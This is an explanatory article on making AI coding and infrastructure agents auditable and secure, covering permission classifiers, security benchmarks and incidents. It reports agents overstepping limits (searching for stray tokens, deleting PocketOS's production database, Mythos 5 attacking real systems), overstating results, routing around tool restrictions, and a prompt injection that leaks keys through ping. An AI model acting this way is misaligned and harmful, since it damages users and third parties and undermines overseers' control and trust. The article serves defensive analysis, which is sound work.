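# Keeping AI coding and infrastructure agents auditable, supervised and secure

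## What coding agents do and how they go wrong

A coding agent is a language model that uses software tools to plan and carry out a programming task over many steps. Earlier coding assistants suggested lines of code for a programmer to accept or ignore. Products such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor's agent mode also run commands, install packages, edit files and push changes to shared repositories. Many developers let them do this with approvals switched off and with the developer's full permissions, according to the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security non-profit. Agents also increasingly work on infrastructure, the servers, networks and databases on which programs run. Using them safely involves limiting what they can access and being able to find out later what they did.

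### The working loop

The model in a coding agent only produces text. Some of that text consists of tool calls, each requesting one action, such as reading a file or running a command. The harness, which is the ordinary program code around the model, checks each request against the current permissions, carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. This cycle repeats until the model writes a closing message instead of a tool call, or until a person interrupts.

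Take an invented but routine case. A developer at an online shop types: "The discount test is failing. Fix it."

| Step | What the model decides | What the harness executes | Whose permissions apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests | Starts the command on the developer's laptop and returns the error: the orders table has no column for discount codes | The developer's account on the laptop |
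| 2 | Read the order code and the database settings | Opens the files and returns their contents, including any password in them | The developer's account |
| 3 | Edit the order code and add a migration (a script that changes a database's structure) | Writes both files into the project folder | The developer's account |
| 4 | Run the migration | Starts the migration tool, which logs in to the database and adds the column | The developer's account on the laptop; on the database, the login in the settings file |
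| 5 | Run the tests again | Returns the result: all pass | As in steps 1 and 4 |
| 6 | Stop and write a summary | Shows the summary and waits | None |

The developer asked for a passing test and never mentioned the database. The model chose to run the migration, and the settings file determined which database received it. This matters little if the file points to a private test copy, but if it points to the database that customers use, the agent has changed a live system with authority the developer never knowingly gave it. The database's log shows the usual login in both cases.

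How much of this a person sees depends on the harness. Claude Code long used a permission prompt to ask the user to approve each tool call that ran a command or changed a file. Its newer "auto mode", described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, allows file reads without a check. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because someone can review them later through version control (the system that stores earlier versions of the code). A second model, the action classifier, allows or blocks each shell command before it runs, unless the user has already set a narrow rule permitting it. In the shop example, steps 2 and 3 run unchecked, while the test runs and the migration normally go through the classifier.

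### How much of the work people hand over

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic and cover only its own product, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Each prompt set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as whether to run a migration to make a test pass. Users who showed more expertise set off about twelve actions per prompt, compared with five for novices, so delegation isn't mainly a beginner's habit.

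Over those seven months, the share of sessions spent deploying, configuring, monitoring or otherwise operating software rose from 14% to 21%. Anthropic also reports average use of 20 hours a week per user. Beyond its own product, it reports that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. A model classified the sessions, so the percentages are approximate. The study also excludes runs with no interactive user, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity, so it probably makes agents look more closely supervised than they are.

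Many users have also turned off some or all permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission prompts bypassed, and that 62% of users have either used that bypass or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. As of June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had a rule allowing any shell command. Another 43% had a rule nearly as broad, such as one allowing any Python command, since a Python script can do almost anything a shell command can. Users approve 97% of the prompts they see, which suggests approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many prompts. Anthropic published these numbers while arguing for replacing prompts with its classifier, so it had an interest in showing that prompts work badly, but counts of settings leave less room for interpretation than comparisons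 of safety do. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user had chosen otherwise.

### Why live infrastructure is different

When an agent edits a repository, its changes usually sit in a folder or on a separate branch until someone merges them. A reviewer can read them line by line, and version control can restore the earlier version. But a command to a live system takes effect immediately for everyone who uses the system. Some commands have no built-in undo, so deleted database rows, for example, can be recovered only if a separate backup exists.

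The change may also leave no trace in the code. If an agent opens a firewall port through a cloud provider's command-line tool, the repository is unchanged, and the only evidence is in the provider's logs, if someone turned them on. Infrastructure as code reduces this problem. Teams describe their servers, networks and databases in text files, and software creates or changes the real systems to match, so colleagues can review an infrastructure change like any other edit. But an agent with cloud credentials can bypass the files with a single command, and the files then no longer describe the running system. Reviewable files also help only if someone reviews them before they run, which nobody did with the migration script in the shop example.

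The division is not strict, because some files in a repository act on infrastructure. OWASP singles out build scripts and deployment workflows, which run automatically in trusted settings with elevated privileges. An agent that edits one of these files can therefore change what runs with those privileges.

Anthropic graded harm in real sessions on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file on one's own machine scored 0, deleting rows from a production database (the one serving real users) scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. Two actions that the classifier blocked inside Anthropic show how quickly the potential harm rises in infrastructure work. In one long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on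 hundreds of GPUs. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing data and Claude tried to get a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. That role would have caused no immediate damage, but it would have extended the blast radius, meaning everything that one later mistake or attack could damage, to the whole account. An agent did delete live data at the software company PocketOS, a case covered under limits on access.

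### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic sorts dangerous actions by why the agent takes them.

The first cause is overeagerness. An overeager agent tries to help with the task by taking steps the user did not authorise. In one entry from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit a login error and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. This does not look hostile, and a hurried engineer might do the same, which is partly why such actions are hard to catch.

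An agent can also make an honest mistake about how much its actions will affect, for example by treating a shared resource as a private one. A user at Anthropic wrote "cancel my job". The agent listed the jobs on the cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to somebody else. Anthropic doesn't assign a cause to this incident, and such mistakes are hard to separate from overeagerness. When an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared git branches, Anthropic classified it as overeagerness, though it could equally be called a mistake. The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy. Clear labels showing who owns a job would prevent some mistakes, but they would do little about an agent that goes looking for tokens, because a lack of information isn't what causes that behavior.

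The third cause is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material the agent reads in order to redirect what the agent does. None of the log entries Anthropic published involves an injection, so these examples come from other sources. OWASP describes an attacker who files a bug report containing hidden instructions and waits for a developer to tell an agent to "fix issue #123". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, analyses an attack on Claude Code. A prompt hidden in a code file directed the agent to read secret keys from a settings file and then run `ping`, a simple network test. The harness required approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for `ping`. `ping` looks up an address before testing it, and that lookup carried the keys to the attacker's server.

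The fourth cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote, "We don't currently see this in practice", and added that it evaluates every model for misalignment before release.

That sentence predates the incidents of summer 2026, and Anthropic's account has changed since. On July 30 it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The test prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic at first called these incidents closer to operational failures. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also named two alignment failures and conceded that "our models are not perfectly aligned". In an assessment of September 9, it called the actions misaligned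 outright and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

The two failures are biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and recklessness, in which it keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. When Anthropic re-ran the episode from various points with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

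Under the narrow definition, Anthropic has not withdrawn its earlier claim. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. The incidents look more like extreme overeagerness than a model pursuing its own goals. But the original sentence should no longer be taken to mean that a model's own dispositions are not a source of danger.

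Later evidence supports this middle position. As Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 kept attacking a real software project in another test even after being told that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise. When Anthropic replayed that run from one point, Mythos 5 launched the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models, so the tendency varies widely between models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases outside cybersecurity exercises in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic rates these as much less severe than the summer's incidents, with minimal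 real-world impact.

Evidence of deliberate sabotage is thinner. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code, but in experimental scenarios. In late November 2026, several developers claimed that Claude had covertly changed their code against instructions. Anthropic disputes this. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026), the most prominent claim began with an audit by a rival model, which the founder making the claim had told to look for sabotage.

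A designer can set limits on an agent without first settling why it might misbehave. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, so that the limits hold whether a forbidden action comes from manipulation, error or a misaligned objective. Anthropic's classifier rests on similar reasoning, since it defends against all four cases by blocking the action. This approach seems right for stopping an action, but it isn't enough for explaining one, because an investigator has to decide whether to fix an instruction, a label, a permission or the model.

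### Prevention, supervision and accountability

Prevention means that the bad action never runs. In the shop example, the password for the live database is not on the laptop, or the harness rejects the migration. Supervision means that a person directs the work and can step in, for instance by reading the migration before it runs. Accountability means that people can establish afterwards what happened, whether it broke a rule and who answers for it. Under OWASP's version, every AI-generated change has a human owner and a record of which developer approved it and which tool and model version produced it.

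Security, supervision and auditability are easy to confuse because a single mechanism can seem to provide all three. A permission prompt, for example, might stop an action, involves a person, and can leave a record of approval. But if the user approves out of habit, the prompt prevents nothing, and the record shows only that someone clicked to approve.

Anthropic's transcripts let it reconstruct in considerable detail what its models had done in test runs that broke into real systems, but keeping those records did not stop the break-ins. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. For evaluations, Anthropic had generally run automated reviews only on a sample of transcripts after the fact. It found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts after a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to look. That search missed a fourth incident, which dated from January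 and came to light in August. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious. For its own test environments, Anthropic has since added a classifier that blocks an apparent escape attempt before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

Good prevention can still leave a poor record. A sandbox, which restricts the files, networks and systems a program can reach, may contain an agent completely without recording what it tried to do. Auditability means keeping enough trustworthy evidence to answer questions later about what happened, and it takes separate design work. In the shop example, the agent used the login from the developer's settings file, so the database's log cannot show whether the developer or the agent changed the orders table. A separate login for the agent would show which one made the change, but it would not prevent a bad migration.

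## Why an agent that can fix code can also attack it

The damage a misdirected agent can do depends on its skill as well as its permissions. In the shop example, an agent that can only run migrations might spoil one table, but one that can also find weaknesses in the software around it might get into systems it has no login for. Developers want agents to have much of that ability, because an agent has to find a weakness before it can fix it.

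### The argument in steps

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do something the software should prevent, and an exploit is an input or program that uses that flaw. A simple vulnerability in Lunary, a platform for building AI applications, once let a logged-in user delete another user's project because the code never checked whether the two belonged to the same organisation.

To fix a bug that lets users delete other people's projects, a programmer reads the deletion code, suspects that a check is missing and tries to delete someone else's project on a test copy. If that works, the programmer adds the check and repeats the test. An attacker takes the same steps up to the successful deletion, but then uses the flaw on someone else's system instead of fixing it.

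An attacker can use a coding harness without modifying it, because its usual loop of tool calls and results also supports the steps of an attack. Each improvement in agents that repair software should therefore also make them better attack tools. This skill is called dual-use because it serves both defence and attack.

Anthropic's *2026 Agentic Coding Trends Report*, published in January 2026, applies the claim to coding agents in general. Anthropic predicts that any engineer will be able to do security reviews that used to take a specialist, and that attackers will use the same abilities to work on a larger scale. It therefore urges engineers to build security in from the start. In the foreword, Anthropic distinguishes its predictions from "certainties about tomorrow". The security section contains no data, and Anthropic sells the agents it recommends for defence.

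The claim could be wrong for at least two reasons. A good fix has to leave the rest of the program working, which an attacker doesn't have to do, so skill at fixing code might not imply skill at attacking it. And a harness tuned for editing code might not help much with attacks.

### The same flaws as attack and repair tasks

In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same agents could find, exploit and repair the same flaws. They rebuilt 25 real software systems, including Lunary, with 40 known flaws for which organisations had offered rewards of $10 to $30,485.

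In the Detect task, the agent received the code without a hint and had to find a flaw and prove it with an exploit. For Exploit, it received a description of one flaw and had to write an exploit that worked on the flawed version and failed on the repaired one. For Patch, it had to change the code so that the researchers' own exploit failed while the software's tests still passed. Each agent had up to three attempts at each task. Two models ran both in a commercial coding harness and in a simple one that the researchers wrote:

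| Model | Harness | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Codex | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| o3 | Researchers' own | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Code | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | Researchers' own | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |

All eight agents that Zhang and colleagues tested could both attack and repair software, exploiting between 32.5% and 67.5% of the flaws and patching between 35% and 90%. Running the models in commercial harnesses greatly improved patching, but o3 exploited only four more of the 40 flaws when run in Codex, and Claude exploited four fewer when run in Claude Code. The researchers suggest that tools for reading and editing files help with repairs and may only complicate exploits.

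Refusals may explain some of this gap. In Codex, o3 refused 14.1% of the time on safety grounds, compared with 0.37% in the researchers' harness, whose prompt presented the model as a security expert hunting for rewards. The researchers also capped their harness at 50 model calls, which complicates the comparison. BountyBench supports the view that agents that can repair code can also attack it, but it gives weaker support to the idea that any tool that is better at coding is better at attacking to the same degree.

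### Finding the flaw is the hard part

The low Detect scores in BountyBench come from early 2025 models. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a benchmark that has grown to 920 real flaws from 139 open-source projects. In one setting, the agent receives an input that crashes the program and the crash report, and only has to write a fix. In the other, it gets only the code and must find a flaw, produce a crashing input and write the fix. Each run in the table had a budget of $10 and 90 minutes.

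| Model and harness | Fixes the flaw when given the crashing input | Finds a flaw and triggers a crash | Finds, triggers and fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 82.3% | 24.9% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, Codex | 58.5% | 30.2% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini CLI | 77.6% | 29.6% | 22.6% |
| Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% |

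Comparisons between generations are approximate because the three older models ran on an initial set of 615 flaws. The older Claude and Gemini models could already fix around four flaws in five, and their successors added only a few percentage points. Success at finding and triggering flaws rose more, by about 15 points for Claude, 18 for Gemini and almost 38 for OpenAI's models. Much of the recent progress has therefore been in finding and triggering flaws, which attackers and defenders both need to do. Once GPT-5.4 had triggered a crash, it almost always produced an acceptable fix.

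The spending limit also affected results. Without the $10 limit, Opus 4.6 triggered a crash in 66.3% of tasks. Learning from failed attempts helped too. When Shi and colleagues restarted failed runs with a summary of the attempt and an explanation of why it had failed, overall success rose by 7.1 percentage points for Opus 4.5 and 4.8 for Sonnet 4.5.

Turning a crash into a working attack takes further work, and this benchmark covers only memory errors in C and C++ programs. It may also overstate how well agents repair code, because a small fraction of the accepted fixes only blocked the program at the point where it crashed and left the underlying defect in place. Some agents also claimed successful repairs that they had never verified.

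### What the AI Cyber Challenge found

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, ran a two-year competition for systems that find and repair software flaws with no human help. In the final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on real open-source software in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 (86%) and patched 43 (68%), at an average cost of about $152 per task. In the semi-final a year earlier, teams had found 37% and patched 25%.

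The competition's rules and scoring favoured defence, with up to six points for a patch and up to two for proving a flaw, but all seven teams still built the ability to attack. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), read the finalists' code and found that every system tested its patches by running the input that had triggered the flaw. Three teams also tried patching without such an input, but they limited how many of these patches they submitted because the patches were more likely to be wrong. The competition's manager, Andrew Carney, said there was evidence that finding a flaw may help a system patch it. This goes further than the original argument, because these systems used a working trigger for the flaw to check that a repair had succeeded.

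The final scores are a poor measure of each system's capability. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to the runner-up's 219.4, largely because its system kept running after two close competitors had stopped. For a cleaner measure, the same study gave plain Claude Code, with a model from early 2025, the triggering inputs for all 63 flaws. It produced correct patches for 33, which two reviewers checked by hand. Ordinary fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program many varied inputs until one breaks it, triggered 34 of the flaws without any language model. Attackers have had fuzzing for years, so not everything these systems found is a new danger. Many of the study's authors work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, but that gives them no obvious reason to report how well the simple methods did.

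### How much comes from the harness

If most of the attack ability came from the harness, a company could limit that ability by controlling who gets the harness. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran one model in five harnesses on 33 security puzzles, including code-breaking and attacks on websites. The model solved between 7 and 15 puzzles, depending on the harness. Four of the harnesses solved 17 between them when they worked separately, and 19 when they could share findings as they worked.

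The top two, versions of the general coding tools Claude Code and Codex, solved 15 each. Two harnesses designed for security work solved 10 and 7, although the one that solved 7 had a $10 spending limit per run. This fairly directly supports the claim that a coding harness supplies what an attacker needs.

Each harness had only one run at each puzzle, so luck may account for some of the spread. The model came from Alias Robotics, the security company that employs most of the researchers. They chose a model of middling ability because they expected a frontier model to solve the easier puzzles in any harness, which would shrink the differences. Their results therefore probably overstate how much the harness matters for the best models.

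Rashidi (2026) surveyed 39 papers in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, and only this one compared harnesses in this way. He concludes from it that the tools a harness offers shape the attack surface (the places where an attacker could get in) as much as any sandbox or policy does. That may be true, but the experiment counted solved puzzles and did not measure exposure to attack.

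Other comparisons differ on how much the harness matters. In CyberGym-E2E, Sonnet 4.5 triggered a crash in 18.1% of tasks in Claude Code and 9.3% in OpenHands, an open-source harness that used up the budget by reading whole files. On ordinary programming tasks, *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found no harness that led consistently across models. On its larger task set, eight of twelve differences between two harnesses were within five points. The harness had a larger effect in *EverydayBench* (2026), which covers general digital work. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32% of tasks there in Codex and 13% in Qwen Code. But changing the model within Claude Code made a bigger difference, from 25% with Haiku 5.5 to 55% with Opus 5.5.

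A poor harness can roughly halve what a model achieves, especially on a tight budget. But the model seems to matter more for how far an agent can go, and capable harnesses are easy to obtain, so withholding one would do little to limit the ability to attack.

### Newer models, misuse and attacks nobody requested

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models on 95 narrow security tasks at four levels of difficulty. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the average pass rates at expert level: 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7. AISI also tests models on a simulated 32-step intrusion into a company network. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete it, succeeding in two of ten attempts.

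OpenAI has since concluded that GPT-6 Astra meets the Critical threshold for security risk in its own safety framework. In OpenAI's tests, Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI has a commercial interest in its models looking capable, but a Critical rating also obliges it to restrict the product.

Criminals and governments can already use commercial coding agents to do much of the work in a real attack. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by GTG-1002, its name for a group it believes the Chinese state sponsors. The group used Claude Code, the same product that developers use, to target roughly thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic, the only source for the estimate, put the AI's share of the work at 80–90%, but also found that Claude often overstated its results.

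A capable agent can also attack something nobody asked it to attack. In July 2026, UK AISI ran 122 attempts at two security challenges with live internet access. In its technical paper, which Willison quotes, AISI counted 19 cases in which agents took unsanctioned action on the real internet. AISI described this behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new". As far as AISI knows, none of these actions succeeded or caused harm. The most serious was the attack by Mythos 5 on a real software project, described earlier. OpenAI says that two of the cases involved its GPT-5.6 Sol. It also says that the prompt named several systems as out of bounds and that AISI had switched off the model's security classifiers.

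In September, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software the target relies on.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports another simulation that points the other way, with 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. Socket sells protection against supply-chain attacks, so it gains little by reporting the reassuring figure. Both results can be true, because a model may misbehave less often in ordinary work and still be more likely to attack when a task invites it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

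### Whether defenders gain more

Defenders have some advantages that these scores don't measure. They own the code, its tests and its history, and they can rebuild the whole system on a private copy. They can also run an agent on new code to catch flaws before release. An attacker targeting a company's private software can usually examine it only from outside. Defenders often start with a bug report or a crash, which puts them in the easier setting of CyberGym-E2E, where newer models succeed more than 80% of the time.

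A fix doesn't protect users until they install it. In the AI Cyber Challenge, competing systems submitted patches in 45 minutes on average. Outside the competition, the exchange between an organisation and the person reporting a flaw can last weeks or months, according to BountyBench (Zhang et al.). Then somebody has to review and release the fix, and every user has to update. Agents have sped up patch writing far more than they have sped up these later stages.

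Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw is. In BountyBench's Exploit task, an agent starts from a description of a flaw, much as an attacker does once a fix is published. Models from early 2025 already produced working exploits for between a third and two-thirds of the flaws described. Users who could once wait a few weeks to install an update may now have much less time.

Not every discovery leads to a fix. The AI Cyber Challenge systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reports that they patched 11 of the 12 in Java and none of the six in C. Agents also add to the backlog of flaws. In one benchmark that Rashidi describes, the best combination of agent and model wrote code that was both correct and secure only 23.8% of the time.

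Defenders seem to have a real advantage when one team controls both the code and where it runs. A company with a web service can find a flaw and deploy the fix the same day. The advantage is much weaker for a library that thousands of other programs include, or for hospital equipment that its owner updates once a year. In such cases attackers may benefit first, even if defenders benefit more in the long run.

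### Giving defenders a head start

AI companies have tried to counter this delay by controlling who gets a capability first. Under Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general release. It gave access to selected companies and maintainers of important software so that they could find and fix flaws before others had a comparable tool. OpenAI already sells GPT-6 Astra, but the public version refuses advanced security requests. OpenAI plans to use its Daybreak programme to expand access with less restrictive safeguards.

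People describe such programmes as "defensive-first", but the phrase means something else in agent design. A defensive-first access programme decides who gets a capability early. Defensive-first design means building limits, checks, records and ways to undo changes into an agent system from the start, on the assumption that the agent may err or someone may misuse it. A company can do either without the other. For example, a bank with early access to a powerful model could still run it with an administrator's password and no log.

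Restricting a model gives defenders a head start only until a rival's model catches up. Mythos Preview was restricted, but GPT-5.5, from a different company, then scored slightly higher on AISI's expert tasks. Defenders also need enough staff to use the extra time. A large software company can assign people to hundreds of new findings, while a volunteer who maintains a popular library may receive hundreds of reports with no staff to handle them. Access rules also depend on the provider correctly judging who is a defender.

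OpenAI distinguishes between malicious people using Astra and Astra taking unauthorised action itself, and says its safeguards must cover both. Vetting customers addresses only the first. In AISI's July tests, agents targeted outsiders even though they were working for a government safety institute.

### What this means for an ordinary team's agent

Being able to attack systems doesn't mean a coding agent will start doing so. The unsanctioned actions in July happened in exercises where the models were told to break into something, with safeguards switched off, and few teams give their agent a task like that.

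However, everyday work also offers smaller opportunities for misuse. In the simulation of 54,218 tasks, the flagged cases that Socket lists include Astra extracting a service's credential to read Slack messages and changing a deployment script to get around a production safeguard. These look like the overeager actions described earlier, but by an agent that has more ways to get around an obstacle.

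Choosing an agent that knows less about security would be a poor response. Such an agent would be worse at finding flaws in the team's own code and checking whether a repair worked, while attackers would keep using whatever model they liked. Refusals have a similar drawback if they block a developer who needs to confirm a flaw on a test copy.

A team using a capable agent should assume that it can reach more than the systems it has a login for, including an internal service with a known unpatched flaw or a forgotten file of passwords. This strengthens the case for sandboxes and for least privilege (giving a program only the access its task requires). The sandbox software also needs prompt updates, given what Astra did to a browser's sandbox in OpenAI's tests.

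Prompt injection adds to this risk, since an attacker who redirects a team's agent gains a skilled tool that is already inside the network and working under a developer's login. No access programme would have vetted the attacker, because these programmes vet the paying customer, who is legitimate.

The same skill is worth using on the team's own code. The evidence is strongest for known flaws that come with an input that triggers them. For these, agents usually produce a fix that passes the tests. Because some of those fixes are shallow, Shi and colleagues recommend treating them as candidates for review. Teams also need to deploy approved fixes quickly, or faster patching gains them little. An authorised security test can look just like an attack in the logs, so someone should record beforehand which systems the agent may test and who approved the testing.

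## Limiting what the agent can reach

Applying least privilege to a coding agent means deciding which logins it holds, which files it can open and which networks it can connect to. If nobody decides, the agent gets access to whatever is on the developer's machine. In April 2026 an agent at the software company PocketOS used a login it had found in a file to delete the live database, and several missing limits contributed to the damage.

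### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to run their bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The deletion happened on April 24, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The founder, Crane, posted the fullest account about thirty hours later. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane wrote that the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the live system.

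The agent ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with a login. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. It searched for an API token, a string that programs use in place of a password, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains at Railway, its hosting company. The token also allowed volumes to be deleted, which Crane says he didn't know. The agent deleted the production volume with a single call to Railway, which took nine seconds and involved no request for confirmation. This also deleted the backups, because Railway stored them on the same volume.

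The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway's head of solutions, Abdelwahab, gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees with Crane about the token and the call, but says only that the agent was trying to fix something unrelated, and doesn't mention staging or a credential mismatch. Those details therefore rest on Crane's account and on the agent's reply when Crane asked it to explain itself, in which it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but a model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what caused the action.

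The two also disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it gives full control. Abdelwahab says that Railway already offered tokens restricted to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, and that the token in this case had the widest scope. He concedes that Railway's process didn't make the choice obvious. Both could be partly right. The narrower tokens are limited in where they work, but Crane also wanted to limit what a token can do. A token for the production project alone might still have been able to delete the production volume.

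Their accounts of the recovery differ mostly because they wrote at different times. When Crane posted, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. On April 27 he wrote that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). Abdelwahab says that the customer has all its data back and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data, which fits the situation before April 27. The later statements seem more reliable, but the claim that nothing is missing comes from Railway, which has an interest in making it.

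PocketOS could not have counted on this outcome. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway support thread, another customer asked for data from before the evening of April 13. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window covered only deletions made in the dashboard. Railway has since extended the window to cover API deletions.

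At each point in the incident, one limit could have prevented the damage or reduced it:

| What happened | Limit that would have helped | Who could have set it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent searched for another credential and found one | No powerful token in any file the agent can read | PocketOS |
| The token worked on production | A token restricted to staging | PocketOS, using a type Railway offered |
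| The agent's call reached Railway | A network rule blocking Railway's API, if the task didn't need it | PocketOS |
| The volume disappeared at once | A delay during which someone can cancel the deletion | Railway |
| The backups disappeared too | A copy stored elsewhere, under a different login | PocketOS or Railway |

The first three would have stopped the deletion, and the last two would have let PocketOS recover quickly without depending on Railway's disaster backups.

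### Why written rules are not enforcement

Crane says that both Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's own project rules warned the agent against destructive actions. The rule the agent quoted afterwards covered "destructive/irreversible git commands" and didn't mention deleting a cloud volume. A person would probably have understood that it still applied, and the agent may have too, but nothing outside the model checked whether the agent followed it.

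Many teams rely on a rules file, a page of instructions in the repository that the harness passes to the model. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested a 278-word rules file with four coding agents on small programming projects. Three of the agents (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model) also faced four temptations:

- a service refused a request, but a forbidden older route would have completed the job;
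- a destructive shortcut was available, with a powerful token lying in a nearby file;
- planted text told the agent to send its own token to another address;
- a file recommended installing an invented software package.

Some runs had no rules file, some had the real one, and some had a neutral file of about the same length. Dhuri switched off permission prompts in every run. In the first three situations, the runs with no file and the runs with the real one had a gate between the agent and a mock service. The gate was a simple program, without a model, that checked each request against a fixed list and blocked the forbidden ones.

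Agents tried to cross the boundary in 5 of the 90 runs behind the gate, three without the rules file and two with it. All five attempts came from OpenCode, and the gate blocked every request. In 7 of the 45 comparable runs with the neutral file and no gate, forbidden requests reached the mock service, which rejected them in three of those runs.

These results can't show whether the rules file restrains an agent. Dhuri had planned to run the first two groups both with and without the gate, but because of a script error they ran only with it. The 15 runs per condition were also fewer than the minimum Dhuri had set in advance for reaching a verdict. Dhuri wrote the rules file, built the tasks and did all the manual scoring alone.

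The file seemed to influence behaviour. In all five runs without it, OpenCode used the powerful token it had found. In five runs with the file, the token never reached the service, though the gate had to block one attempt. But the file also had an effect Dhuri did not intend. Codex's score on hidden tests of ordinary programming fell from 99.0% to 67.7% with the file, because Codex applied a rule about repeated requests to parts of the program that the task had not mentioned. The other three agents read the same rule differently, and their scores barely changed.

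This fits the argument in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* that a separate component outside the model, called a reference monitor, should check every requested action against an explicit policy before it runs. The paper accepts that better-trained models can substantially reduce successful attacks. However, natural-language instructions are ambiguous, and a model's behaviour can vary between runs or change when an attacker alters its input. A policy is also easier to tighten safely. If the monitor works correctly, removing a permission can't reopen something it already blocks. Adding a sentence to a rules file doesn't guarantee this, as Codex's lower score shows.

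Rashidi describes one system of this kind, in which a strict policy cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to zero. Its designers assumed that nobody had compromised the system itself. A monitor also enforces only the rules someone has written down, and Dhuri's gate worked because Dhuri knew every forbidden route in advance.

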